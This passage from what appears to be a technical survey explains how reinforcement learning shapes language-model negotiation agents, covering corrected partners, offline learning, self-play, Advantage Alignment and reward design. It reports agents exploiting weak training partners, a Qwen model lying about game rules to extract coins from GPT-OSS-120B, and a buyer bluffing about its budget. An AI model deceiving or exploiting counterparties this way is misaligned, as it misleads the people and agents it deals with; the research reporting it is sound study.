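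Kwon and colleagues sorted the practice conversations by this score and sent the 500 most novel to an expert. The expert took over for the partner at the surprising point and finished the negotiation with the agent. The researchers added these conversations to the training data, retrained the partner on all of it, and let the agent continue practising for points. If the agent had been repeating one unfair proposal, the retrained partner should disagree or end the conversation, and the tactic should stop earning points. The partner changes between rounds, but it learns to copy the expert and is never trained to win points itself.

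The expert was another imitation model, because the researchers left human experts for later work. They trained the expert on the whole dataset. To give it something to teach, they trained the agent and its first partner only on a poor part of the dataset, the dialogues in which fewer than half the dialogue acts were unique. The experiment therefore tests whether a partner with poor data can recover some of what better data contains, not whether human corrections would supply the refusals missing from the original recordings.

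In simulated tests over 20 training runs, the agent that practised against an uncorrected partner won the largest advantage over its opponent but had the lowest agreement rate and the lowest share of Pareto-optimal deals. A version that mixed in regular imitation updates, as in 2017, compromised too much. The agent with the corrected partner came between the two, keeping a high advantage and reaching more agreements than the agent with the uncorrected partner. The opponent in these tests was the same expert that had supplied the corrections, which probably favoured the new method.

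In one printed scenario, the agent trained with the uncorrected partner kept demanding every object, worth 10 points to it, and got no deal. The agent trained with the corrected partner asked for everything except one hat, and the expert agreed. By the listed values, the agent scored 9 and the expert 2. The second agent was hardly generous, but giving up one point got it a deal that was nearly the best possible for itself.

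The pattern was the same when 101 people each negotiated with all the agents. The agent with the corrected partner had a larger advantage than the mixed version and reached more agreements than the agent with the uncorrected partner. People rated it among the fairest and most effective and said they would like it to represent them, but they also rated it the biggest pushover. Even the expert scored less than the people it faced. Kwon and colleagues conclude that people bargain harder than the recorded dialogues suggest, which is a reason to doubt that any model trained on those dialogues can serve as the expert for long.

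In addition to retraining the partner, they trained the agent directly on the expert's conversations. This produced more Pareto-optimal deals but a smaller advantage for the agent. Imitating good compromises makes an agent more willing to concede in general, whereas an agent trained with a better partner can still bargain aggressively wherever that works.

The best way to pick conversations depends on how bad the partner is to begin with. When Kwon and colleagues started from more varied data, sending the expert 500 random conversations worked better than sending the most novel ones. They estimate that a person would need less than a minute per conversation, so 50 people could handle a round of 500 in about ten minutes. Human correction therefore looks practical, and it would be a much stronger test of the idea.

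### Learning from recordings alone

A developer can also train an agent without a simulated partner. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used offline reinforcement learning to train a seller for the Craigslist task, using only the recorded human negotiations. People wrote all the buyers' replies in that data, so the agent had no artificial partner whose weaknesses it could exploit.

The core of CHAI is a network called a Q-function. It takes the conversation so far and a possible next message, and estimates the total reward that will follow. Training goes through the recorded turns one at a time and moves each estimate towards

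r + γ · (highest estimate among possible next messages, after the buyer's real reply)

Here r is the reward received on that turn, which is normally zero until the negotiation ends, and γ discounts later rewards. Training passes the estimates backwards from the final price to the messages that led to it. If a seller in one recording handled the opening well and a seller in another handled a similar ending well, the Q-function can learn to value the combination even though neither seller did both, which is how the method can improve on the people it learns from.

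Choosing the message with the highest estimated value tends to select one that the Q-function overestimates. A Q-function gives an estimate for any message, including gibberish and absurd prices, and some of its estimates for unfamiliar messages will be far too high. An agent that practises with a partner would discover the error by trying the message, but one that learns only from recordings never gets that correction.

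Verma and colleagues therefore considered only messages generated by GPT-2, a language model they had trained further on the Craigslist dialogues. They drew prices from between 70% and 100% of the previous offer, roughly the range that human sellers used. In a live negotiation, CHAI generates five messages and five prices, scores all 25 combinations, and picks one at random, favoring higher scores. Because the language model always supplies the wording, reward training cannot corrupt it.

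Three versions of CHAI negotiated with five automated buyers and sold the item 80% to 89% of the time. Their average price was 65% to 67% of the listing price, counting failed sales as zero. The language model without the Q-function averaged 21%. He and colleagues had trained an earlier agent with one simulated buyer and rewarded it for price. It sold to two of the five buyers every time at the full listing price, but to the other three at most 11% of the time. This is strong evidence that training against one partner can produce a strategy that works only on certain opponents. CHAI was more consistent, but another of He and colleagues' agents, rewarded for longer conversations, earned about the same revenue as CHAI.

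Learning from recordings instead of with an artificial partner did not by itself prevent hard bargaining, because the reward still determines how much a lost sale matters. When Verma and colleagues rewarded CHAI only for the sale price, a rule-based buyer accepted 34% of the time. Acceptance rose to 66% with their final reward, which subtracts 20 points for a rejection.

When negotiating with people, CHAI sometimes conceded too easily. Selling a wireless access point listed at a firm price of $65, it asked for $52, dropped to $40 as soon as the buyer named that price, and later accepted $35. It also raised its price in another conversation, offering a pair of phone batteries for $6 and then asking for $7, which the buyer complained was unfair. The 16 people in the study still rated its conversation as more coherent and human-like than that of the plain language model or He and colleagues'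 price-rewarded agent.

CHAI's main limitation is that it cannot learn how a buyer would respond to something no recorded seller tried. For example, if no seller made the same demand five times, the recordings cannot show how many buyers would have left. The restrictions on wording and price keep the agent close to what sellers did, which protects it from bad guesses but prevents it from discovering a good strategy outside that range.

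The agent's behavior also depends on the task in the recorded negotiations it is trained on. In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Shea and Yu (2024) tested a seller based on CHAI in a used-car negotiation. The seller could accept no less than $12,500, and the buyer could pay no more than $13,500. Against a GPT-4 buyer, the seller's average price was $13,224, which gave it 72% of the available surplus. It ranked second to last of eight systems on fairness, measured by how evenly the two sides shared the gain. Shea and Yu suspect a mismatch between this task and the Craigslist data, which gives no reservation prices. But 72% is a good result for a seller trained to get a high price, so the result is better evidence of uneven deals than of poor bargaining.

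*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) tries to add the missing experience to the recordings. One model finds a poor move in a finished conversation and replaces it with a better one. Another model then writes the rest of the conversation for both sides, and a third scores the outcome. The agent learns from the enlarged collection, which includes moves that nobody made. However, the replies to those moves come from a model, so the agent may again learn to rely on concessions that a real person would refuse.

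## Training both sides at once

If the partner also learns, it should adapt to the agent's tricks until they stop working. But this makes the agent's task harder, because the value of a demand changes as the partner learns, and what the partner learns depends on the agent's earlier demands.

Two agents that each pursue their own points can also settle into strategies that are bad for both. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, and some equilibria leave both sides worse off than they could be. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two players who each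 follow their own interest end up with 1 point each instead of 3. Players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by punishing defection, but reinforcement learning agents trained together often end up defecting anyway.

Whether bargaining works the same way depends largely on what the two sides get when both ask for too much.

### Small networks that can refuse each other

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of small networks on a game based on Deal or No Deal, without any human dialogues. Two agents divide a random pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each agent privately values the items differently. They take turns making proposals, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they run out of turns, both get nothing.

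Selfish agents received their own points as the reward, and prosocial agents received the two sides' combined points. In some runs, each agent saw the other's proposals. In others, the proposals were hidden, so agents had to accept offers without seeing them, and they could exchange only strings of up to six symbols, drawn from a set of 11 that had no meaning at the start. The table gives the combined points as a percentage of the highest possible total.

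| Agents | Visible proposals | Symbols only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 87% | 75% | 87% | 77% |
| Prosocial | 93% | 99% | 92% | 95% |

The selfish agents bargained reasonably when they could see each other's proposals. Each got slightly more than half of what the pool was worth to it. Both made concessions, with the first agent's final reward 24 percentage points below the value of its opening demand and the second's 18 points below. Greed on both sides would have worked poorly, because an agent can refuse a bad offer and both get nothing if neither gives way.

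The selfish agents found a way to weaken that threat. In an early version with exactly ten turns, the first agent could wait until its last turn to make a lopsided offer, which the other had to accept or get nothing. These games lasted 9.99 turns on average, and the combined score fell to 76%. Cao and colleagues removed the advantage by choosing a random limit of 4 to 10 turns.

When the selfish agents could exchange only symbols, they learned to say nothing useful. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, and in their hidden proposals they asked for everything. To check what the messages contained, Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to guess each agent's values from them. Its guesses were right 21% of the time for the first selfish agent and 25% for the second, where chance was 20%. In the prosocial pairs, they were right 26% of the time for the first agent and 81% for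 the second. The second agent had learned to report its values, and the first used them to work out the best division.

Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, but this conclusion turned out to be too strong. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) used a different game and found that partly competing agents can learn to communicate with standard methods, and that they communicate more the more their interests overlap.

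Using a prosocial reward to curb greed leaves an agent open to exploitation by agents that do not share that reward. Cao and colleagues also trained a single agent with a community of ten others, some selfish and some prosocial. When a selfish agent could tell its partners apart by a name tag, it took 95% to 100% of the available value from the prosocial ones.

### A game in which greed always pays

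*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the human norms of cooperation that language models have already absorbed would keep them from mutual greed. It used a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games, each with ten rounds.

In the first bargaining game, Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each round. Each kind of object is worth either 1 or 10 points apiece to a player, and both players can see all the values. They send no messages. Each states how many of each object it wants, at the same time as the other, and a formula settles the division:

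objects received = quantity available × own request / max(quantity available, both requests added together)

If the two requests fit within the quantity available, both players get what they asked for. If not, each gets a share in proportion to its request. Neither player can refuse, and every round yields some reward.

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing ten hats, ten books and ten balls. A hat is worth 10 points to Alice and 1 to Bob, a book is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and a ball is worth 1 to both. If Alice asks for the hats and half the balls, and Bob asks for the books and the other half, each scores 105. If Alice instead asks for ten of everything while Bob's request stays the same, she still gets all the hats. The requests for books add up to 20, so she gets 5 of them, and the requests for balls add up to 15, so she gets 10 × 10/15, or about 6.7. Her score rises to 111.7 and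 Bob's falls to 53.3. If Bob also asks for everything, they split every pile evenly and each scores 60.

| | Bob shares | Bob asks for everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice shares** | Alice 105, Bob 105 | Alice 53.3, Bob 111.7 |
| **Alice asks for everything** | Alice 111.7, Bob 53.3 | Alice 60, Bob 60 |

Asking for everything raises Alice's score by 6.7 points and lowers Bob's by 51.7, whatever Bob does. Bob gains and Alice loses the same amounts when he asks for everything, so when both do it, each ends up 45 points worse off. Averaged over all the values the game can assign, each player earns 127.5 points a round when both share sensibly and 82.5 when both ask for everything.

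The second game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. The players divide ten coins, and each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want under the same formula. The game then reveals both hands and both requests, so the players can spot any lie before the next round. If both always ask for all ten coins, each averages 27.5 points a round. If they always let the player with the winning hand take all the coins, each averages 50, but the player with the losing hand has to take nothing that round and trust the other to do the same later.

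Piche and colleagues trained several openly available models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played against the latest version of itself, so both sides were learning. They used a policy gradient method and calculated the baseline from other games with the same random values or hands. Each side's words got credit only for that side's points.

All the models reached the greedy payoffs in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the researchers had disguised the choices as "A" and "B", the models started out fairly cooperative, and training removed that cooperation. The evidence for a cooperative starting point is weaker in the two bargaining games. The Qwen models rose above the greedy payoff for a while and then fell back to it, whereas the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to the greedy payoff. In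 Trust-and-Split, the trained agents bargained hard but in usable language. They told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) got a very different result by training GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal itself. In each round, two identical copies played 500 games, and the researchers trained the model on the dialogues of each side that scored above average. After ten rounds, the agreement rate between the copies had risen from 6.8% to 96.4%. In games with people, it rose from 13.3% to 76.5%, and the model's overall score rose from 0.8 to 4.9.

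In games with people, the model earned about 6 points per deal before training and 6.4 after, calculated by dividing overall score by agreement rate. So it had mostly learned to close deals, and Liao and colleagues found little sign of better bargaining tactics. They attribute the gain to the model following the rules and no longer inventing objects or contradicting earlier offers. In Deal or No Deal, two copies that insist on everything score zero, and the filter discards their conversations. In Split No-Comm, under Piche and colleagues' formula, two greedy players still collect about 65% of what they could have earned, and neither can do better in a single round by conceding alone. The difference in rules probably explains much of the difference in results, although Liao and colleagues also trained briefly and started with a model that could barely finish a game.

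### Rewarding a partner for good behaviour

Piche and colleagues' remedy is Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues developed for small networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). In that paper, ordinary agents had also learned to bid high for every item in a similar game. The division formula comes from that game.

An advantage is a player's points from a given round onwards, minus the baseline. Ordinary training adjusts the agent's words by its own advantage, A, alone. Advantage Alignment adds a second term that also depends on the partner's advantage, B:

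credit in round t = A(t) + β · γ · B(t) · [γ·A(t−1) + γ²·A(t−2) + …]

The square brackets contain a running record of how well the agent has done, and γ, a number slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. B(t) measures whether the current round is going well for the partner. β sets how much the extra term counts, and when it is zero, the method is the same as ordinary training.

If the agent has been doing well, the extra term makes actions that help the partner more likely and actions that hurt the partner less likely. If the agent has been doing badly, both effects reverse. In an invented example with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent's advantages were +2 in the last round and +1 in the one before, so the sum in brackets is 1.8 + 0.81 = 2.61. The agent now makes a request that leaves the partner an item, with an advantage of −1 for itself and +3 for the partner. Ordinary training would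 discourage this request. The extra term adds 0.9 × 3 × 2.61, or about 7, which brings the total to about +6 and makes the request more likely. If the two earlier advantages had been −2 and −1, the total would be about −8.

Duque and colleagues derive the term by assuming that the partner tends to choose the actions that earn it the most reward. The agent should therefore increase the partner's reward in the next rounds after a good round, so that the partner repeats what it just did, and reduce it after a bad one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the result closely resembles tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for games with more than two players, which adds one such term for every other player.

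Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, and present this as a guarantee of stability. But mutual greed can also be an equilibrium, so the method has to steer agents away from it before they settle there.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B this way in eight separate runs per game. The table gives average points per round, with the first-named agent's score first. In Split No-Comm, the greedy and cooperative agents follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, they are trained models, with the greedy agent rewarded for its own points and the cooperative agent for the sum of both sides' points.

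| Agent and partner | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperative with greedy | 68.3 vs. 141.7 | 17.5 vs. 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0 vs. 86.5 | 26.2 vs. 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 134 vs. 102.7 | 44.9 vs. 37.1 |

When paired with its own kind, the new agent earned much more than greedy agents do, and it lost little to a greedy partner. In each bargaining game, the average for same-kind pairings includes two failed runs out of eight, which ended at roughly the greedy payoff. This implies that the six successful runs averaged about 119 points in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split. The failed runs also developed language drift and often broke the required format. When Piche and colleagues used the same settings with another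 model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs in Trust-and-Split broke down.

However, the last row of the table shows that the agent took advantage of a partner that always cooperates. It scored 134 in Split No-Comm, more than the 127.5 it would get by sharing sensibly, and its partner scored much less. The agent had learned restraint with partners that retaliated, so it might still bargain hard with a person who gives in easily. Piche and colleagues did not test it with people.

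Copying the partner's behaviour can also trap two agents in mutual defection, a known weakness. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), two language models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma without messages and fell out of step, one returning to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 each had decided that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. When the models could talk, one explained that it was defecting for a single round and hoped to cooperate afterwards, and both then cooperated. An agent that retaliates in a negotiation should therefore probably say why.

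### Trying to exploit the result

Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to earn as much as possible from partners that did not learn. One partner was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with open weights, set to a low level of reasoning. A Qwen model less than a tenth its size began to exploit it in Trust-and-Split after roughly 50 training steps, and the gap between their scores kept widening. The smaller model sometimes misstated the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would write that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and the other side should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and used its reasoning for the arithmetic. A single run against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, had a similar result.

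The same training failed against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. In eight runs, the new agent found no way to outscore its partner and learned to cooperate, because the partner retaliated against greedy play in later rounds. This is good evidence that the Advantage Alignment agent is robust, though an agent trained with a different method might still find a weakness.

Training with Advantage Alignment requires the partner's rewards, because B(t) appears in the formula. A developer who simulates both sides has these rewards, but a company whose agent deals with customers or another company's agent generally does not. Once trained, the agent needs only the information an ordinary player has. It does need a history of earlier rounds. In the first round the brackets in the formula are empty, which makes the extra term zero, so the method suits repeated dealings better than a single sale.

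### Frozen partners, learning partners and past versions

Freezing the partner makes learning more stable because the payoff from each demand doesn't shift while the agent is learning it. It also prevents both sides from becoming greedy together and avoids the loss of English that Lewis and colleagues saw when they updated both. Liu and colleagues train only the buyer, against a language model seller whose behaviour they regulate. However, the agent may simply learn the partner's weaknesses, as the Qwen model did with GPT-OSS-120B.

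How much this matters depends on the partner. Chawla and colleagues' agent learned to concede when it trained with a fixed selfish partner, and Piche and colleagues' exploiter learned to cooperate with a fixed partner that retaliated. An agent trained with Advantage Alignment could therefore be a useful fixed partner for training other agents, including those whose developers cannot use the method themselves.

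A partner that learns alongside the agent can learn to counter the agent's tricks as they appear, and it needs no human data, but the two sides may adapt to each other in ways that help neither. One compromise is to update only one side at a time. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains a language model against a frozen copy of its current version and replaces the copy at every training iteration. The partner stays fixed during each update but is replaced by the updated model right afterwards, so this alone would not stop both sides from becoming greedier over many updates.

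Another compromise is to keep a pool of the agent's past versions. Piche and colleagues drew the partner from such a pool in half of their Advantage Alignment games and used the current version in the rest. Storing many versions was cheap, because they trained only a small set of added parameters and left the underlying model alone. They then removed one component at a time, with three runs for each variant:

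| Training method | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with pool | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Advantage Alignment without pool | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Pool without Advantage Alignment | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The pool made a large difference in Split No-Comm, where all three runs without it turned greedy. This was unlikely to be bad luck, because if each run had a one in four chance of failing, as in the main experiment, all three would fail less than 2% of the time. But the pool did not help in the other two games, and on its own it did not prevent greed in any of the three.

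A pool can fail in this way because its members are too similar. If an agent is becoming greedy, its recent versions are greedy too, and practice with them gives it little incentive to change. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got a better result with more varied partners. Their small networks played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, half the time with another learning agent and half the time with a randomly drawn fixed strategy, without being told which. The agents learned to cooperate using ordinary reinforcement learning, without access to their partners' rewards.

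Agents that trained only with another learner ended up defecting, and so did agents that were told who their partner was. Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps. The random strategies force an agent to work out its partner's behaviour during the game and adjust to it. An agent that adjusts can be pressured into cooperating, so other agents learn to pressure it. When two such agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. The researchers confirmed each step in a separate experiment, but only in the prisoner's dilemma, which has two possible moves and no conversation. It is also much easier to generate random strategies for that game than to generate a comparable variety of human-like negotiators.

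*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), from researchers at Google DeepMind and two universities, builds a pool of partners more deliberately. Its agents play Deal or No Deal by exchanging proposals. The pool starts with one simple strategy for each side. In each cycle, the researchers simulate games between all the strategies, calculate how often each should appear as a partner, train a new strategy against that mixture, and add it to the pool. Each new agent's learning problem stays stable because it practises only with frozen partners.

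Some versions choose the mixture with John Nash's bargaining rule, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If no deal is worth zero, a 6–6 split gives a product of 36 and an 8–4 split gives 32, so the rule favours the even split although both add up to 12. In tests with human participants, the best agents and their human partners achieved combined scores comparable to those of two people negotiating with each other.

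## Setting the reward and the cost of no deal

Most of the agents in earlier sections got nothing for a failed negotiation. A developer can also subtract points for failure, and can separately set how much an agent loses by accepting a deal that is worse than no deal. These choices help determine whether reinforcement learning makes the agent bargain harder or less hard.

Two studies from April 2026 trained language models to bargain over the prices of real products with nearly the same learning method, but got opposite results. Liu and colleagues turned a soft buyer into a very hard one. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, imitation first made the models harder bargainers, and reinforcement learning then made them soft again. The studies differed in the reward, the training partner and the starting model, so comparing them cannot isolate a single cause,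 but the details of each narrow down the possibilities.

### A reward for savings

Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to buy products taken from Amazon price records, using 802 products for training and 128 for testing. The seller was another copy of the same model that stayed fixed during training. Each side could send up to six messages. A message contained reasoning hidden from the other side, a line or two of dialogue, and a formal move such as an offer of $35 or a decision to quit.

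When the two sides agree on a price, the buyer's reward is

reward = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

If the budget is above the seller's cost, the reward is the buyer's share of the surplus. For one test product, a bottle of cologne, the buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. A price of $30 saves the buyer $26 out of a possible $32.76, for a reward of 0.79. The formula counts only the buyer's gain, unlike the fair reward that Chawla and colleagues tried.

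| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Deal at the seller's cost | 1 |
| Deal at the buyer's full budget | 0 |
| Either side quits, or the turns run out | 0 |
| Buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the message format | −1 |

For some products the budget was below the seller's cost, so the buyer's best option was to leave without a deal and receive a reward of zero. The buyer learned from the −1 reward to stay within its budget in the first few rounds of training. In the final tests, the untrained buyer offered more than its budget about 10% of the time, and the trained buyer did so 0.1% of the time.

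Software also checked the seller's replies and blocked any sale below cost. Without this check, the buyer could have earned points by confusing the seller into selling at a loss. The check removed one weakness of using a fixed seller, but the seller could still give in too easily at any price above its cost.

### Low openings, deadlock and recovery

Training ran for 60 iterations of 512 negotiations each, with the buyer negotiating eight times over each of 64 products. Liu and colleagues divide the run into four phases.

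- **Iterations 0 to 12:** The untrained buyer opened with offers close to its budget. It quickly learned to open much lower, and its savings rose.
- **Iterations 12 to 20:** Its openings became so low that the seller kept refusing. Conversations dragged on, and the agreement rate sank to its lowest point in the run.
- **Iterations 20 to 30:** The buyer opened slightly higher, and the agreement rate recovered.
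- **Iterations 30 to 60:** Its openings fell again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

The second phase resembles the trouble the 2017 agent had negotiating with people who refused its offers after it had finished training. This buyer encountered refusals during training, so it could learn from the zero rewards.

During the deadlock, the average reward stopped rising but did not collapse, because a few excellent deals made up for the failures. For example, a buyer that gets 45% of the surplus and reaches a deal 80% of the time averages 0.36, the same as a buyer that gets 90% and reaches a deal 40% of the time. A developer who watched only the average reward would see no change while the deal rate halved.

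### The group-relative update

Both April studies used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method. The model attempts the same negotiation several times, eight in both studies, with the same product and private limits, and GRPO compares the attempts with one another. The 2017 agent instead compared each result with its average over all earlier negotiations, so a good performance in a difficult negotiation could still be penalized.

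The comparison gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The advantage then takes the place of r − b, the reward minus the baseline, in the policy gradient update.

If four attempts earn 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.37, so the advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training strongly reinforces the rare extreme win and discourages the two deadlocks. It does not reinforce the moderate deal, because that deal's reward equals the average.

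Now suppose the win and both deadlocks began with the same $10 offer, while the moderate deal began with $40. The three pushes on the $10 opening are +1.63, −0.82 and −0.82, which cancel out, so the probability of that opening doesn't change. This resembles the plateau in the second phase.

The update's effects on the words after the opening don't cancel in the same way. If the winning attempt moved up to $30 in time and the other two stayed at $10, the update makes moving up more likely. As the buyer gets better at this, the $10 opening leads to more deals, its average reward rises above 0.3, and the update starts to make that opening more likely too. This could explain why the buyer's openings fell again after iteration 30 without causing another deadlock.

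If every attempt ends without a deal, they all earn zero reward, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. A seller that refuses every offer is therefore no more useful for training than one that accepts every offer.

### Results with familiar and unfamiliar sellers

The trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.77 in the main test, nearly twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the same role.

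| Buyer | Seller | Average reward | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen | Untrained Qwen | 0.01 | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Untrained Qwen | 0.40 | 92% |
| Trained Qwen | Untrained Qwen | 0.77 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 91% |
| Trained Qwen | GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 75% |

The main test used products that were new to the buyer, but the seller was the model it had trained with. When GPT-5.4 replaced that model as seller, the trained buyer's agreement rate fell from 92% to 75%, while GPT-5.4 as buyer still reached a deal in 91% of negotiations. The 2017 agent's agreement rate fell similarly when it negotiated with people instead of its training partner.

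The trained buyer still earned a higher average reward than GPT-5.4 did as buyer, though the exact margin is unclear. Liu and colleagues report 0.408 as both its average reward and its share of the surplus in completed deals, which cannot both be right if a quarter of the negotiations earned nothing. If 0.408 is the average reward, the buyer got about 54% of the surplus per completed deal. If it is the share per completed deal, the average reward was about 0.31, which is still higher than GPT-5.4's.

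Liu and colleagues also instructed the original seller to behave in difficult ways. The trained buyer reached a deal 77% of the time when the seller begged for a higher price, 73% when the seller was insulting, and 40% when the seller refused almost everything. GPT-5.4 reached a deal with the begging seller 89% of the time, though on worse terms, and with the stubborn seller only 7% of the time.

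In one printed conversation, the trained buyer opened by offering $10 for cologne listed at $70. All of the sellers were language models, so it is unknown how many human sellers would keep talking after such an offer.

In that conversation, the seller said it could not go below $30. The buyer offered $25 and then $30, which it said was its limit, although its budget was $56. The seller accepted. The untrained buyer had opened at $50 for the same bottle, said $56 was its maximum, and paid that amount.

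Liu and colleagues credit the trained buyer's later success to persuasion. The buyer's bluff about its limit may have helped, since the seller noted in its private reasoning that the buyer had capped its offer. But the seller also reasoned that $30 left a reasonable margin over its cost, and it had named that price itself before the buyer made any real argument. Repeating the same offers with neutral wording would show how much the persuasion added.

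### Reinforcement learning that made models softer

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes a pilot study with two smaller Qwen models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers first trained them to imitate negotiations that another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had held with itself. They then trained each Qwen model by reinforcement learning, randomly assigning it the role of buyer or seller against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed.

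The table covers negotiations with GPT-4.1 in which a mutually beneficial deal was possible. Each cell gives the agreement rate, the surplus share in completed deals, and their product, which approximates the average share when failed negotiations count as zero.

| Model and role | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70%, 22%, 16% | 86%, 41%, 35% | 70%, 20%, 14% |
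| 8B seller | 80%, 33%, 26% | 70%, 61%, 43% | 78%, 32%, 25% |
| 14B buyer | 97%, 23%, 23% | 72%, 45%, 32% | 96%, 22%, 21% |
| 14B seller | 97%, 39%, 38% | 49%, 58%, 29% | 99%, 40%, 40% |

Imitation nearly doubled the surplus share in three of the four cases and raised it by about half in the other. It also cut the agreement rate, except for the 8B buyer, which had been so weak that learning basic negotiation helped it. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes. The pattern was the same against o3-mini, which neither Qwen model had trained against.

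Imitation made these models harder bargainers because they copied DeepSeek-R1, which negotiated under instructions that recommended aggressive opening offers and gradual concessions. The imitation models in earlier sections had copied ordinary people, most of whom reached a deal quickly, and so they gave in too easily.

Hua and colleagues saw the opposite sequence in their small language model. In one task, where players should protect the resources they need most and give up the rest, imitation made the model more likely to concede too much. Reinforcement learning made it more selective across their negotiation tasks, mainly by teaching it to stop giving in after a first refusal. It also cut the rate of failed negotiations in Deal or No Deal from 4.5% after imitation to 0.5%. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model bargain harder or softer, depending partly on how hard it bargained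 beforehand.

### When a refusal and a loss earn the same

The reward in the bilateral trade study has four parts:

reward = 0.5 × format + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share

Format is the share of the agent's messages that contain a valid command, and execution is the share of those commands that run without error. Consistency falls if the agent accepts an offer worse than one it has already refused, or proposes terms worse than ones the other side has rejected. Each part ranges from 0 to 1, and the maximum reward is 2.5.

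The surplus term is zero both when the agent walks away and when it agrees to a price beyond its own limit, even though the paper's formal description of the game gives such a deal a value of minus infinity. In one of the paper's scenarios, a seller needs at least $1,100 for a laptop and the buyer can pay at most $850. A seller that refuses to sell can earn 1.5 points for format, execution and consistency, and so can a seller that accepts $850 and loses $250.

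GRPO cannot correct this mistake. If three attempts end in refusal and a fourth in a sale below cost, all four earn 1.5 and every advantage is zero. With a reward like the one Liu and colleagues use, the four attempts would earn 0, 0, 0 and −1. Each refusal would have an advantage of +0.58 and the sale an advantage of −1.73, so the update would strongly discourage selling below cost.

The smaller model did make this mistake. When no price could suit both sides, the 8B seller agreed to a loss against GPT-4.1 in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, the rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5%. The 14B seller's rate never exceeded 0.25%, so the flaw in the reward did little harm to a model that already avoided selling at a loss.

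The researchers blame the same flaw for the loss of surplus. That part of the reward can be positive for closing a deal but is always zero for walking away, so they think reinforcement learning taught the models to close even bad deals. They propose penalizing any deal beyond the agent's limit, training against a wider range of opponents, and training in stages that teach the agent to respect its limit before rewarding it for surplus.

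The penalty should help with loss-making deals, but the explanation for the lost surplus is less convincing. The surplus term rewards roughly the last number in each table cell, which already counts every failure as zero. Reinforcement learning lowered this number in three of the four cases, even against the opponent the models had trained with. For the 8B buyer, it fell from 35% to 14%. The agreement rate also fell, which a bias towards closing deals cannot explain.

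The final models were also very close to where they had started on almost every measure, so something in the second stage may have undone the imitation training. Applying the same reinforcement learning to models without imitation training would help show whether the reward was responsible.

### When a penalty for no deal works

A charge for loss-making deals makes an agent more willing to leave, whereas a charge for failed negotiations makes it more willing to settle. To see how much the second kind changes, suppose a moderate offer reliably earns m points, a firm demand earns h points if the partner accepts it, and a failed negotiation earns d. The firm demand is the better choice when the partner's chance of accepting it is greater than

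(m − d) / (h − d)

The table applies this to the earlier example, where the firm demand earned 0.9 once and failed twice, and the moderate offer earned 0.3.

| Value of no deal | Acceptance rate that justifies the firm demand | Advantage of the win | Advantage of the moderate deal | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | +1.63 | 0 | −0.82 |
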